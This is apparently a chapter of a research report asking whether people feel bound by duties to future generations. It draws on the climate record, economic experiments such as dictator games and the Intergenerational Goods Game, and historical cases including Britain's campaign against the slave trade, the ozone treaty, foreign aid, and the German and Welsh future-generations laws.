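| 2021 | Human influence is unequivocal |

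A government could reasonably have been unsure in 1990 how much warming to expect and when. But in the 1992 climate convention, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason" for delay. They accepted a duty to act despite uncertainty, so uncertainty is a weak excuse for breaching it.

Some companies had even less excuse. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared the warming projections that scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, had made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. They found that between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were accurate. On average, the company's scientists projected warming of about 0.2°C a decade, close to both the actual rate and independent projections. They also expected human-caused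 warming to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years.

In an earlier study of 187 ExxonMobil documents, Supran and Oreskes found that about four-fifths of the company's internal documents and scientific papers that took a position accepted that people were causing climate change, while about four-fifths of its paid newspaper articles expressed doubt. ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public. Whatever its motives, ignorance is a poor explanation for the conduct of managers who had read the projections.

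Ignorance is a better explanation of voters' inaction, but it has become less adequate over time. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Loh and Ren*, cite surveys in which 86 per cent of people worldwide, and 73 per cent of Americans, believed that climate change was happening. They point out that many of these believers still do not act, and suggest that persuading them to do so may achieve more than trying to convince the remaining 14 per cent.

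Emissions grew more slowly after doubt had shrunk, but solar power was also becoming much cheaper, so it is hard to say how much the greater certainty contributed. Fossil emissions still reached a record in 2025, four years after the UN climate panel had called the human influence unequivocal. People can also accept that the climate is changing and expect the damage to be mild. A small minority of sceptics can have a large effect if they are in government, as the US Environmental Protection Agency's decision to reverse its finding on greenhouse gases shows.

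Doubt is also hard to separate from the other causes. Companies that wanted to prevent regulation helped spread doubt, and people who did not want to change their habits had a motive to believe them.

### An illustrative update

Probability gives a rough idea of how much these rivals weaken the inference from inaction to weak duty. Suppose an observer begins by thinking that the duty is equally likely to be weak or strong. She expects inaction with probability 0.9 if the duty is weak and 0.1 if it is strong. She then observes inaction. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the duty is weak becomes

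0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Now suppose she realises that free-riding often prevents action even among people with a strong duty, and so raises the second figure to 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60 per cent. The same facts about emissions are now much weaker evidence.

A second obstacle weakens them further. With a strong duty, free-riding cut the chance of action from 0.9 to 0.4, a loss of five-ninths. If lobbying independently removes five-ninths of what is left, the chance of action falls to about 0.18 and the chance of inaction rises to about 0.82.

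| Obstacles | Inaction if duty is weak | Inaction if duty is strong | Probability that duty is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Free-riding | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Free-riding and lobbying | 0.9 | 0.82 | 52% |

These obstacles would also make inaction more likely under a weak duty, but its probability in that case is already 0.9 and can't rise much. Even if it rose to 1, the last result would be only 55 per cent.

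The inputs to this calculation are all invented, and it ignores the fact that governments have taken some action and that duties come in more than two strengths. It still shows that further evidence of inaction adds little once inaction is likely whether the duty is weak or strong. An observer would learn more from conduct that the rival explanations cannot account for. Suppose she was 60 per cent confident that the duty was weak, then found that governments also neglected their own future citizens on a matter where foreigners could not free-ride. If she thought this neglect three times as likely under a weak duty as under a strong one, her confidence would rise to about 82 per cent.

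### Duties that give way under pressure

A duty that binds strongly should hold under some pressure, so giving way to lobbying or the incentive to free-ride could itself be a sign that the duty is weak, even though the update treats these as alternative explanations. Whether it is depends on the kind of pressure and on who gave way.

Cutting emissions usually does some good even when other countries refuse to cut theirs, although governments often call it pointless. In Maggi and Staiger's model, each tonne does the same damage whatever other countries emit, until the point of collapse. If damage rises more steeply as the planet warms, preventing a tonne does even more good when others are polluting heavily. Cuts lose some of their value if factories move abroad, but Legal Planet reported in 2015 that places that had taken the lead showed no observable economic harm as a result. A government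 that holds back because others have not acted is usually objecting to unfairness or expense, and its cuts would still have helped people in 2100.

The objection to unfairness has some force. The philosopher Liam Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* that people need not make up for what others fail to do. On his view, a country owes only the share it would owe if every country did its part. But it still owes that share, and most rich countries have not done even that much.

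A country that would do its share under an enforceable treaty, but does less without one, is an intermediate case. It will make some sacrifice for future people as long as its neighbours do too. The duty binds it with help from other living parties, which the definition of binding allows. Without that help, which future people cannot provide, the duty binds it only weakly.

What lobbying shows about the strength of a duty depends on who holds the duty. If most citizens want a carbon tax and a few companies stop it, the outcome is little evidence of how strongly the citizens feel bound, except that they did not fight hard enough to win. It is stronger evidence about a minister who thinks she owes future people protection but drops the tax to keep a donor. It is also evidence about the companies' directors, who have duties to later generations too and would not have paid for the lobbying if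 those duties had bound them strongly. Lobbying may therefore clear the public of indifference, but not the people with most influence over the result.

Lobbying also delays protection for people who are alive and can vote. Researchers in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and tobacco companies disputed the link for decades. A government that gives way to oil companies may therefore feel no less bound to future people than to its own voters. But smokers and the governments that paid for their treatment could sue, and in 1998 the largest American tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years. People born in 2100 will be unable to recover anything from today's directors and ministers.

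## Experiments in which the affected people cannot respond

Laboratory experiments can remove several factors that make the climate record hard to interpret. There is no lobbying by coal companies, and participants know from the instructions exactly what a selfish choice will cost others. The simplest experiments involve two strangers and a few dollars. In more elaborate ones, groups of strangers represent successive generations.

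### Giving to someone who cannot refuse

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one player some money, such as $10, and lets them share any amount of it with an anonymous second player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. Comparing the two games shows how much of people's generosity depends on the other person's power to retaliate.

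In a 2011 meta-analysis of dictator experiments, Christoph Engel found that 64 per cent of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28.3 per cent of the money, as reported in *Taking games* (Flage, 2025). In the ultimatum game, the average offer is about 40 per cent, according to *Social preferences across different populations*. Most recipients reject offers of 20 per cent or less, so even a selfish player has good reason to offer more.

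On these averages, a stranger who cannot refuse the offer gets $2.83 out of $10, roughly 70 per cent of the $4 or so that goes to a stranger who can. The two averages come from different sets of experiments, however. How much a powerless stranger gets depends heavily on the dictator, since more than a third give nothing and the rest give about 44 per cent on average.

*Social preferences across different populations* finds that the less developed a country is, the harder it is to detect a difference between people's offers in the two games. Most of what researchers know about behavior in the dictator game comes from richer countries and may not hold everywhere.

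Players in the dictator game also share less often if they can avoid the decision. In an experiment by Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber, 61 per cent of people shared in the standard game, but only 23 per cent did when they could opt out of playing. Some people who share when they have to decide would evidently rather avoid the decision, and future people cannot confront them with it.

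### When people can take as well as give

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, tested how having more options affects a dictator's generosity. He paired students at the University of Maryland, gave each student $5, and gave one student in each pair, the dictator, another $5. In the basic version, dictators could only give. In other versions they could also take some of the other student's $5. In the last version, both students first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

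| What dictators could do | Dictators who gave something | Average result for the other student |
|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | gained $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | gained $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 10% | lost $2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 6% | lost $1.00 |

If dictators gave only because they cared how much the other student ended up with, those who gave $2 in the first version would have given $2 in the others too. List suggests that people infer from the available choices what a decent person would do. A student who has just received free money looks greedy if she shares nothing when she can only keep it or share it, but restrained if she could also have taken money from the other student.

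Nicholas Bardsley found a similar effect before List did. Engel's meta-analysis reported no significant effect of adding an option to take, but Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed his data in 2014 and found a substantial one, according to the *Dictator games* entry in FORRT's register of replications.

These results show that gifts in the standard game are poor evidence of a duty to the powerless. The last version of List's experiment is better evidence of restraint, because 34 of the 47 dictators took nothing from a stranger who had earned $5 and could not stop them. When the money was a windfall, the typical dictator took $4.50.

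Emitting CO2 is closer to taking than to failing to give, because it leaves later people worse off than they would otherwise have been. How much people limit their emissions may therefore depend on whether they think a stable climate already belongs to later generations. Flage analysed 39 experiments in which all the money started with the recipient and the dictator could take it. Dictators left 35.5 per cent, compared with the 27.5 per cent they gave in ordinary dictator games, and they took less if the recipient had earned the money. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, which combines 33 studies, finds that dictators also leave recipients more when the players divide a loss.

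But people born in 2100 have not earned anything, and no law gives them a share of the atmosphere. An oil company's directors can easily regard the right to emit as the company's own. Flage also found that people take less when the money is hypothetical, which is another reason to expect survey answers to exaggerate what people would really give up.

### The Intergenerational Goods Game

In a dictator game, one person alone decides what another gets, but the climate that later people inherit depends on the choices of many. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduced the Intergenerational Goods Game, in which what later players inherit also depends on the choices of several people.

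1. Five strangers share a pool of 100 units. Each takes between 0 and 20 units and receives money for them.
2. If the five take no more than 50 units in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next five people.
3. If they take more than 50, the pool stays empty and no later group gets anything from it.
4. After each group there is an 80 per cent chance that another follows.

A fair share is 10 units, worth about 50 cents. If every group takes exactly the limit, L = 50 units, and another group follows with probability δ = 0.8, the groups together earn L / (1 − δ) = 250 units on average. If the first group takes all 100 units, its successors get nothing.

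In an ordinary shared fishery, each boat gains when the others hold back. In this game, a player's pay depends only on what that player takes, and only later groups benefit from restraint, so nobody can free-ride on the rest of the group. But a player who expects someone else in the group to ruin the pool may still think it pointless to hold back.

Hauser and colleagues began with 20 pools and let each player decide freely how much to take. Sixty-eight per cent of players took 10 units or fewer, but only four of the 18 pools that continued to a second group were still full. Two were full for the third group and none for the fourth.

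### Why groups of mostly restrained people ruined the pool

If four players take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is gone. The other four could save it only by taking 7.5 units each on average, without knowing that they needed to. As a first approximation, then, all five players have to take a fair share. If each does so with probability 0.68, the chance that all five do is

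0.68^5 ≈ 0.15

The actual figure for the first groups was close, at 4 out of 20 (20 per cent). A single player who decided for all five would have saved the pool 68 per cent of the time.

A ruined pool is therefore weak evidence of how many people were willing to hold back. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that 68 per cent of people take a fair share and that only 20 per cent do. A group would ruin its pool about 85 per cent of the time in the first population and almost 100 per cent of the time in the second. After seeing one group do so, she should raise her probability that the population is the more selfish one only from 50 to 54 per cent. In most of the groups that failed, a minority of players ruined the pool.

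The atmosphere differs from the pool because one country's cuts help even if others fail to act, so widespread restraint should be visible in the emissions figures. The pool's arithmetic applies better to collective targets. Missing the 1.5°C target, for example, would not by itself show that most people or most governments ignored their duty, although individual governments' weak pledges are evidence against those governments.

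### A binding vote

Hauser and colleagues then ran 20 new pools with a vote. Each player proposed an amount between 0 and 20, and all five players received the median, the third-highest proposal. Every pool survived until the game ended.

Votes in this game are better evidence of concern for successors than votes in most experiments. In a fishery, selfish people have a reason to vote for a limit on everyone's catch, since it leaves more fish for them. In this game, a selfish player gets the most by voting for 20, yet 88 per cent of players proposed 10 or less.

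The vote helped in two ways. First, only three of the five players had to propose a fair share. If each does so with probability p, the chance that at least three do is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With p at 0.68, a pool's chance of surviving a generation is 81 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when all five people have to cooperate. More people also chose restraint, which raises p to 0.88 and the chance of survival to almost 99 per cent. Both effects matter if the pool is to last. At 81 per cent a generation, only about 4 per cent of pools would survive 15 generations, but at just under 99 per cent, about 80 per cent would. Hauser and colleagues ran simulations with their players' real decisions and got a similar figure, 84 per cent.

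They explain the rise from 68 to 88 per cent mainly by reassurance. Many people are conditional cooperators, who will hold back if others do but do not want to be the only one. Under the vote, everyone in the group gets the same amount, so nobody risks being the only one to lose out.

Voting also reduced the sacrifice that restraint required. A player who votes for 10 units rather than 20 gives something up only if that vote decides the outcome, which happens when the other four split two against two. If each of the others votes for a fair share with probability 0.88, the chance of such a split is about 7 per cent. The player then gives up 0.7 units on average, compared with 10 units when there is no vote. The extra votes for restraint may therefore partly reflect this smaller sacrifice.

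An experiment by Paul and colleagues shows how far people's votes can differ from their private choices when those affected are powerless. Zach Groff, who has worked with Hauser, describes it in an essay on whether democracy helps those who cannot vote. People first chose a snack and then voted on whether to ban snacks made with eggs from caged hens. About 80 per cent of those who had just chosen such a snack voted for the ban. Paul and colleagues found some support for the idea that people lacked information when they chose, but little for the idea that they voted merely to express an opinion. This counts somewhat against the suggestion that people vote for restraint because voting for it demands little of them.

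A vote can only carry out what most voters want. If 40 per cent of people were willing to take a fair share, a vote would save the pool in 32 per cent of groups of five, compared with 1 per cent without a vote. In a group of 101, however, the chance of a majority for restraint would be only about 2 per cent.

### Raising the price of restraint

Hauser and colleagues also lowered the limit, so players had to give up more to preserve the pool. The table shows the proportion of groups, across all generations, that received a full pool and stayed within the limit.

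| Rule | Limit | Fair share | Given up by each player | Groups that preserved the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 50 | 10 | 10 | 6% |
| Vote | 50 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Vote | 40 | 8 | 12 | 81% |
| Vote | 30 | 6 | 14 | 71% |

When the cost rose by four units, or about 20 cents, more than a quarter of groups failed. Players were willing to protect their successors, but less so as the cost rose.

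The likelihood that successors would exist mattered less. Groups preserved the pool 94 per cent of the time when the chance of another group was 70 per cent instead of 80, and 89 per cent of the time when it was 60 per cent.

### Two players outside the vote

In another version, three of the five players voted among themselves and had to accept the result, while the other two took whatever they liked. These groups preserved the pool in 32 per cent of cases. In the simulations, only 1.5 per cent of pools survived 15 generations.

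A survival rate of 1.5 per cent after 15 generations corresponds to roughly a three-in-four chance of survival in each one. The partial vote fails because every generation has to keep within the limit, and the first that exceeds it ruins the pool for all later ones. An observer who watched only one or two generations might still think the vote worked fairly well.

Hauser and colleagues compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, which bound some countries but not others. They still conclude that many citizens will make sacrifices if institutions help them to. Hauser and Rand repeated this view in a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, and a reader objected that the results were not so heartening. There is no world government to bind every country, so the world is closer to the partial vote, in which most pools collapse.

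The objection is sound and makes the experiment more useful for interpreting the climate record. Many people in the partial vote showed restraint, and their successors still lost everything. If international climate policy has the same structure, it could have failed even if the duty binds most people to some degree. But the experiment does not excuse any government for pricing emissions below the level that would protect its own citizens.

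Hauser and colleagues also compared 128 countries and found that the more democratic ones score higher on an index of sustainable energy. They call the result preliminary because it is a correlation. The index also rewards secure and affordable energy, which mostly benefits people alive today, but the link remained when they looked only at the environmental part.

### A limit that nobody knows exactly

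Real ecosystems have no published limit. In earlier experiments with ordinary public goods, people generally cooperated less when they did not know how much cooperation was needed. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, repeated the game with 415 players and a limit of 40 units. Some players knew the limit, and others knew only that it was between 30 and 50.

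| | Limit known | Limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that preserved the pool, no vote | 16.7% | 23.1% |
| Groups that preserved the pool, with a vote | 87.5% | 84.6% |
| Players who took 8 units or fewer, no vote | 52% | 48% |
| Players who proposed 8 units or fewer, with a vote | 76% | 64% |

The vote again made a large difference. Uncertainty about the limit made little difference, but each of the four versions had only ten pools, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In simulations that reshuffled the players into new groups, uncertainty lowered the success rate under the vote from 90 to 78 per cent. If those rates held for five generations, 60 per cent of pools with a known limit would survive, compared with 29 per cent of those with an uncertain limit.

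Balmford and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement came from the median rule alone, by applying it to the amounts that players had chosen without a vote. In these simulations the success rate rose from 19 to 33 per cent with a known limit, and from 8 to 56 per cent with an uncertain one. Real votes succeeded much more often, so voting must also have changed what people chose. The 33 per cent figure is shaky because only two groups with a known limit and no vote reached a second generation, so the simulations of all later generations drew on the choices of ten people.

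Players also reported what they expected the others to do. Those who expected restraint showed more themselves, as conditional cooperators would. But among players with the same expectations, proposals under the vote were about 3 units lower than amounts taken without one. Balmford and colleagues conclude that the vote itself encouraged people to cooperate. Some of the difference could also arise because a single vote is unlikely to be decisive, so proposing restraint is less likely to reduce a player's own earnings.

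In 2018 an independent team led by the economist Colin Camerer repeated 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. The main finding, on voting, was among the results it reproduced.

### Rewards that go to somebody else

Players in the Intergenerational Goods Game never benefit from preserving the pool, so the game cannot show how much more they would preserve if they benefited themselves. Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues (2013) made that comparison in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*. Players in groups of six received €40 each, and each group had to contribute €120 to prevent a simulated climate disaster. If the group succeeded, the experimenters would provide a further €45 per player. Some players would get this money the next day and others seven weeks later. For a third set, the experimenters would spend it on planting oak trees, which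 would absorb carbon for decades and mainly benefit people in the future.

Groups cooperated less when they had to wait seven weeks than when they had to wait a day. When the money went to trees, many players still contributed, but no group reached the target.

The groups in all three versions had the same size and target, so the difficulty of coordinating six people cannot by itself explain why people contributed less when others stood to gain. But spending €45 on oaks might do later people less than €45 worth of good. A player who cared about them as much as about herself could then reasonably have contributed less than she would for cash.

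Appointing someone to speak for the absent group may help. In a 2017 experiment by Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues, groups of three in Japan chose between a larger payment for themselves and a sustainable option that left more for the next group. When one member was assigned to speak for the next group, the share of groups choosing the sustainable option rose from 28 to 60 per cent. This gives some support to Brandstedt's conjecture that people who would ignore the future cannot simply dominate those who speak up for it.

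### Small sums, online workers and no lobbyists

Hauser and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Each player received 50 cents for taking part and up to $1 more, depending on the player's choices. A household with an income of $50,000 that gave up 1 per cent of it for the climate would lose $500 a year, a thousand times what a fair share cost a player in the basic game.

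Larger stakes seem to make people a little less generous. Larney, Rotella and Barclay combined 31 studies in *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* and found that dictators gave a slightly smaller share when there was more to divide, while ultimatum offers hardly changed. Hauser and colleagues cite evidence that online workers cooperate about as much as people in laboratories who play for ten times the money. Ten times 50 cents is only $5, so neither finding shows what people would do if protecting their successors meant giving up a car or a job.

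The sample was also selective, because players had to pass a quiz on the rules and only about half did. Those who passed understood exactly how a selfish choice would affect the next group, whereas many voters know less about what a fuel tax would do.

The players' restraint may not have come from a sense of duty. Hauser and colleagues did not ask them whether they felt they owed the next group anything. The instructions drew attention to the limit and to the people who would come later, and List's results suggest that such cues affect what people think a decent person would do. Balmford and colleagues add that people's behaviour in such games does not reliably match what they do about the climate outside the laboratory.

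The successors in these games were living people who joined the experiment soon afterwards, so the games test how people treat anonymous strangers who cannot retaliate. They do not test whether people neglect strangers more when those strangers are not yet born. About two-thirds of players in the original unregulated game, and half in the later one, took no more than a fair share when this restraint cost them 50 or 60 cents.

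Nobody in the game could make money by persuading others to vote for a higher limit, and nobody was much richer than anyone else. Balmford and colleagues cite an experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues in which groups cooperated less when elected representatives decided for them, so the results for a direct vote may not carry over to parliaments, even without lobbyists. Lobbying would not have to change many minds to have a large effect. If a campaign persuaded one in four of the 88 per cent to vote for more than a fair share, the chance that a group of five kept within the limit would fall from 99 to 78 per cent. Only 29 per cent of pools would survive five generations, instead of 93 per cent.

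## Cases of costly restraint toward people without power

Players in the Intergenerational Goods Game gave up less than a dollar each. Governments have sometimes given up far more for people who could not retaliate, so climate change may be an unrepresentative case. Other cases, from the slave trade to cheap solar power, help test whether it is. In each, it matters how much was given up, who bore the loss, what the restrained party gained, and who enforced the restraint. If a country gained more than it lost, or if others could punish it, its conduct is weak evidence that it acted out of duty.

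### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

In 1807 Parliament banned British ships from the slave trade. Over the previous 15 years those ships had carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies grew more than half the world's sugar. For the next sixty years Britain bribed, pressed and sometimes forced other countries to give up the slave trade too. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in it, mainly from disease, and that it cost an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year.

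| Source of loss, 1808–67 | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| The slave trade itself, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |

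These items add up to 1.95 per cent, which is 0.17 percentage points more than 1.78. That difference equals the line for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the line above it, since that line includes supplies to traders.

Very little of the estimated cost was public spending. Most was business that Britain gave up or lost to competitors, so the estimate depends on how much trade Britain would otherwise have had. In the 35 years after 1807, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter while production in rival slave economies more than tripled. If Britain would have lost market share anyway, the estimate is too high. Even half of it, though, would be almost four times the 0.23 per cent of national income that rich countries gave in untied aid (aid that recipients can spend where they like) between 1975 and 1996.

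Kaufmann and Pape find that Britain gained nothing material in return. The naval bases it acquired in West Africa were of almost no other use at the time. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the sugar colonies were already in decline, which would mean that Britain gave up little. But sugar output reached a record in 1805, and Kaufmann and Pape regard his thesis as discredited.

Almost everyone in Britain paid something, including the abolitionists, who bought the same expensive sugar as their neighbours. The sailors who died had little say in the policy, since only about one man in seven could vote even after the reform of 1832. When Parliament freed the slaves in British colonies in 1833, it gave their owners £20 million and the slaves nothing. The government borrowed most of the money, and the Treasury says it finished repaying the debt in 2015, so part of the cost fell on people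 who were not yet born in 1833.

### Why Britain kept paying

Kaufmann and Pape trace the policy to religious politics at home. Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, formed the core of the abolitionist movement and saw the slave trade as part of a wider corruption in English society. From 1835 the two main parties were so evenly matched that both needed the abolitionists' votes. Kaufmann and Pape call such a deal between politicians and moral activists a "saintly logroll". They suspect that concern for foreigners alone is almost never strong enough to make a society accept high costs.

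Other evidence suggests that principle played a larger part. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of votes in Parliament on whether to end the naval patrols. They found that ideology was the main reason members supported the patrols. Both accounts can be true, since some members may have voted from conviction while their party leaders were concerned about seats, and the Dissenters could have wanted to purify England and also cared about Africans.

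Strong feelings were not enough to make most individuals act. In Asterisk's *making sense of moral change*, the historian Christopher Brown discusses the many people who learned about the slave trade, thought it evil and did nothing. He describes a gap between holding a value and feeling compelled to act on it. In this report's terms, these people accepted the duty but were not bound by it.

Parliament had not knowingly agreed to sixty years of losses, because the British at first expected other nations to follow quickly, according to Kaufmann and Pape. They persisted after this proved wrong, and *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) gives some reasons besides the abolitionist vote. Governments feared losing prestige if they gave up, Lord Palmerston was personally committed to the campaign as foreign secretary, and the Foreign Office had set up a Slave Trade Department in 1821,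 which gave abolitionist societies access to government. Abolitionists suffered one large defeat, in 1846, when Parliament began to remove the extra duty on foreign sugar, including sugar grown by slaves, because many voters and non-voters wanted cheaper food.

The same article disputes how much the navy achieved. Patrols stopped only about a tenth of the traffic. Brazil banned the trade in 1831, but the ban had no effect until the 1850s, when the Brazilian state was stronger and its leaders had their own reasons to enforce it. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade, but they count diplomatic and military pressure on Brazil and Spanish Cuba among those efforts. The criticism matters more for anyone who wants to copy the campaign than for judging the strength of the duty, which depends on what Britain was willing to lose.

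Enslaved people also had some power. A revolt ended slavery in the colony that became Haiti, and a large rebellion in Jamaica in 1831 hastened emancipation in the British colonies. But the British naval patrols were for the benefit of captives on ships such as Portuguese slavers off West Africa, who could not reward or punish British voters.

### The ozone treaty

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs, gases that destroy the ozone layer and were used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. Without that layer, much more of the sunlight that causes skin cancer would reach the ground. Every country has since joined, and they have stopped using about 99 per cent of the chemicals the treaty covers. Scientists expect the layer to return to its 1980 state over most of the world by about 2040.

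The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) why the United States led the way on the Montreal Protocol but rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change ten years later. He compared estimates of what each treaty would do for Americans, using figures from the Environmental Protection Agency for Montreal and from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto.

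| Billions of dollars, United States only | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |

Free-riding was no obstacle in the ozone case, since the United States stood to gain about 65 times what it spent even if no other country acted. Industry also resisted less than it might have. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986, when it could hope to sell the substitutes.

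Many of the people the Montreal Protocol protects were not alive when it was signed in 1987. The Environmental Protection Agency expected the treaty to prevent more than five million deaths from skin cancer among Americans by 2165. The American government therefore took future citizens into account, but doing so required almost no sacrifice. Even at a hundredth of their estimated value, the benefits would have been $36 billion, against a cost of $21 billion, so a government with only a very weak duty to the future would still have signed.

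Poorer countries had less to gain from the Montreal Protocol, which phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, and had more urgent uses for their money. In 1990 richer countries set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of complying. The treaty also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries that stay outside it. Governments of the day could therefore reward countries for complying and threaten to penalize those that stayed out.

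### Foreign aid

In 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted a target for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid to poorer ones, and most donors were to reach it by the middle of the decade. Like the recipients of climate finance, the people aid is meant to help can speak up but have little power over donors.

Donors as a group have never given as much as 0.4 per cent of their national income since. Kaufmann and Pape, using OECD data, put the average for 1975 to 1996 at 0.33 per cent, including aid that recipients had to spend on the donor's own goods. The OECD's preliminary figure for 2024 was also 0.33 per cent, or about $212 billion. The amount of aid had grown because donors' incomes had risen a great deal, while the share they were willing to give up had stayed the same.

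Aid fell by about 7 per cent in real terms in 2024. In 2025 the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, and Germany, France and Britain reduced their aid budgets. In mid-2025 the OECD projected that aid would fall by another 9 to 17 per cent that year.

Britain's experience shows that putting an aid target into law may add little. Parliament made the target of 0.7 per cent of national income law in 2015, after the government had met it for two years. The government cut aid to 0.5 per cent in 2021, citing the cost of the pandemic, and in 2025 it announced a further cut to 0.3 per cent by 2027 to pay for defence. Under the 2015 Act, a minister who misses the target only has to explain why to Parliament, and nobody can take the matter to court. The headline figures also overstate what Britain gives up for people abroad. In 2023, more than a quarter of British aid was spent on refugees and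 asylum seekers in Britain.

A few countries have done much better for a long time. Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden all exceeded 0.7 per cent in 2024, and the three Scandinavian countries first did so in the 1970s. Norway gave an average of 1 per cent between 1975 and 1996, about four-fifths of it untied. That is more than half of Kaufmann and Pape's estimate for the slave trade campaign, and no other country could have punished Norway for giving less. Aid does buy some influence and goodwill, but larger countries want those as well and pay less for them. (Norway is also a large exporter of oil and gas, so its generosity to poor people now alive has not stopped it from selling fuels that will harm later ones.)

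### The German climate ruling

Since 1994, Germany's constitution has required the state to protect the natural foundations of life, "also in responsibility for future generations". In March 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court used this clause in a case that young Germans and others had brought against the country's 2019 climate law. The law aimed to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 55 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030, but did not set out in enough detail what should happen after that.

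The judges relied on an estimate by government advisers that from 2020 Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of CO2 as its share of a global limit. The law would have left less than a billion tonnes of this for after 2030. People living in the 2030s would then have faced either drastic restrictions on almost everything they did or a breach of the limit. The Court held that this violated the claimants' own freedom, and it gave legislators until the end of 2022 to plan further ahead.

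The Court held that unborn people do not yet have individual rights, so it protected them through living people young enough to share some of their interests. A claimant aged 20 in 2021 can sue over what will happen in the 2040s, but may have little personal stake in what happens in 2150.

The government moved faster than it had to. Within about two months of the ruling's publication, the Bundestag had raised the 2030 target to 65 per cent, set a 2040 target of 88 per cent, and brought forward the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The Court had not required a tougher target for 2030. A federal election was due that September and the Greens were doing well in the polls, so tougher targets also made political sense.

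Legislators have since kept the targets but loosened the rules for enforcing them. Under the original law, a ministry whose sector emitted too much in one year had to produce an emergency programme. The transport ministry missed its limits repeatedly, and its minister warned that compliance might mean a ban on weekend driving. In 2024 the Bundestag replaced the yearly limits for each sector with an overall test that requires the government to act only if projections show excessive emissions two years in a row. That May, a Berlin court ruled that the government's climate programme was inadequate, and the government appealed.

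Germany has also struggled to fund its climate policy. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into its climate fund, because this broke the constitutional limit on debt. Supporters of that limit defend it, like climate policy, as a protection for future generations. In March 2025 legislators changed the constitution to allow a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and for climate neutrality by 2045, with €100 billion reserved for the climate fund. Later taxpayers will service the loans, so this resembles Broome's plan for cutting emissions without asking the living to pay.

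### Wales's Future Generations Act

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act of 2015 requires public bodies, including councils, health boards and the Welsh Government, to set objectives that serve seven national goals, which cover more than climate, and to consider the long-term effects of what they do. A Future Generations Commissioner advises these bodies and can review their conduct. They must publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations, but may reject them if they give reasons.

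Campaigners often cite the decision by Wales's First Minister, Mark Drakeford, to cancel a relief road for the M4 motorway around Newport in 2019, against the planning inspector's advice. Sophie Howe, the first Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, had opposed the road. Drakeford said that Wales could not afford it, and that he would have refused it anyway because of the environmental damage. The decision left local drivers with continued traffic jams but saved taxpayers well over a billion pounds. It is consistent with a binding duty to future generations, but financial caution alone might have led to the same decision.

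Courts have given the Act little force. When campaigners invoked it against a school closure in 2019, a High Court judge refused to hear the argument in full and called the duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". The Auditor General for Wales, who must examine how public bodies apply the Act, reported in *No time to lose* (2025) that it had influenced how they work but was not driving the system-wide change that legislators had intended. A Welsh council has to show that it thought about the future but can then do much as it planned, whereas players in the laboratory had to accept the result of their vote.

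### Clean energy and the fall in emissions in 2026

Solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars have done more for future people than most appeals to conscience. Corinne Le Quéré of the University of East Anglia led an analysis of their effect, which *Nature Climate Change* published alongside the 2026 carbon budget. According to MeteoWeb's *Clima, il calo delle emissioni globali è un'illusione* (2026), fossil CO2 emissions grew by 0.8 per cent a year between 2019 and 2025, and would have grown by 1.9 per cent without these technologies. Emissions in 2025 would then have been about 12 per cent above their 2019 level instead of 5 per cent.

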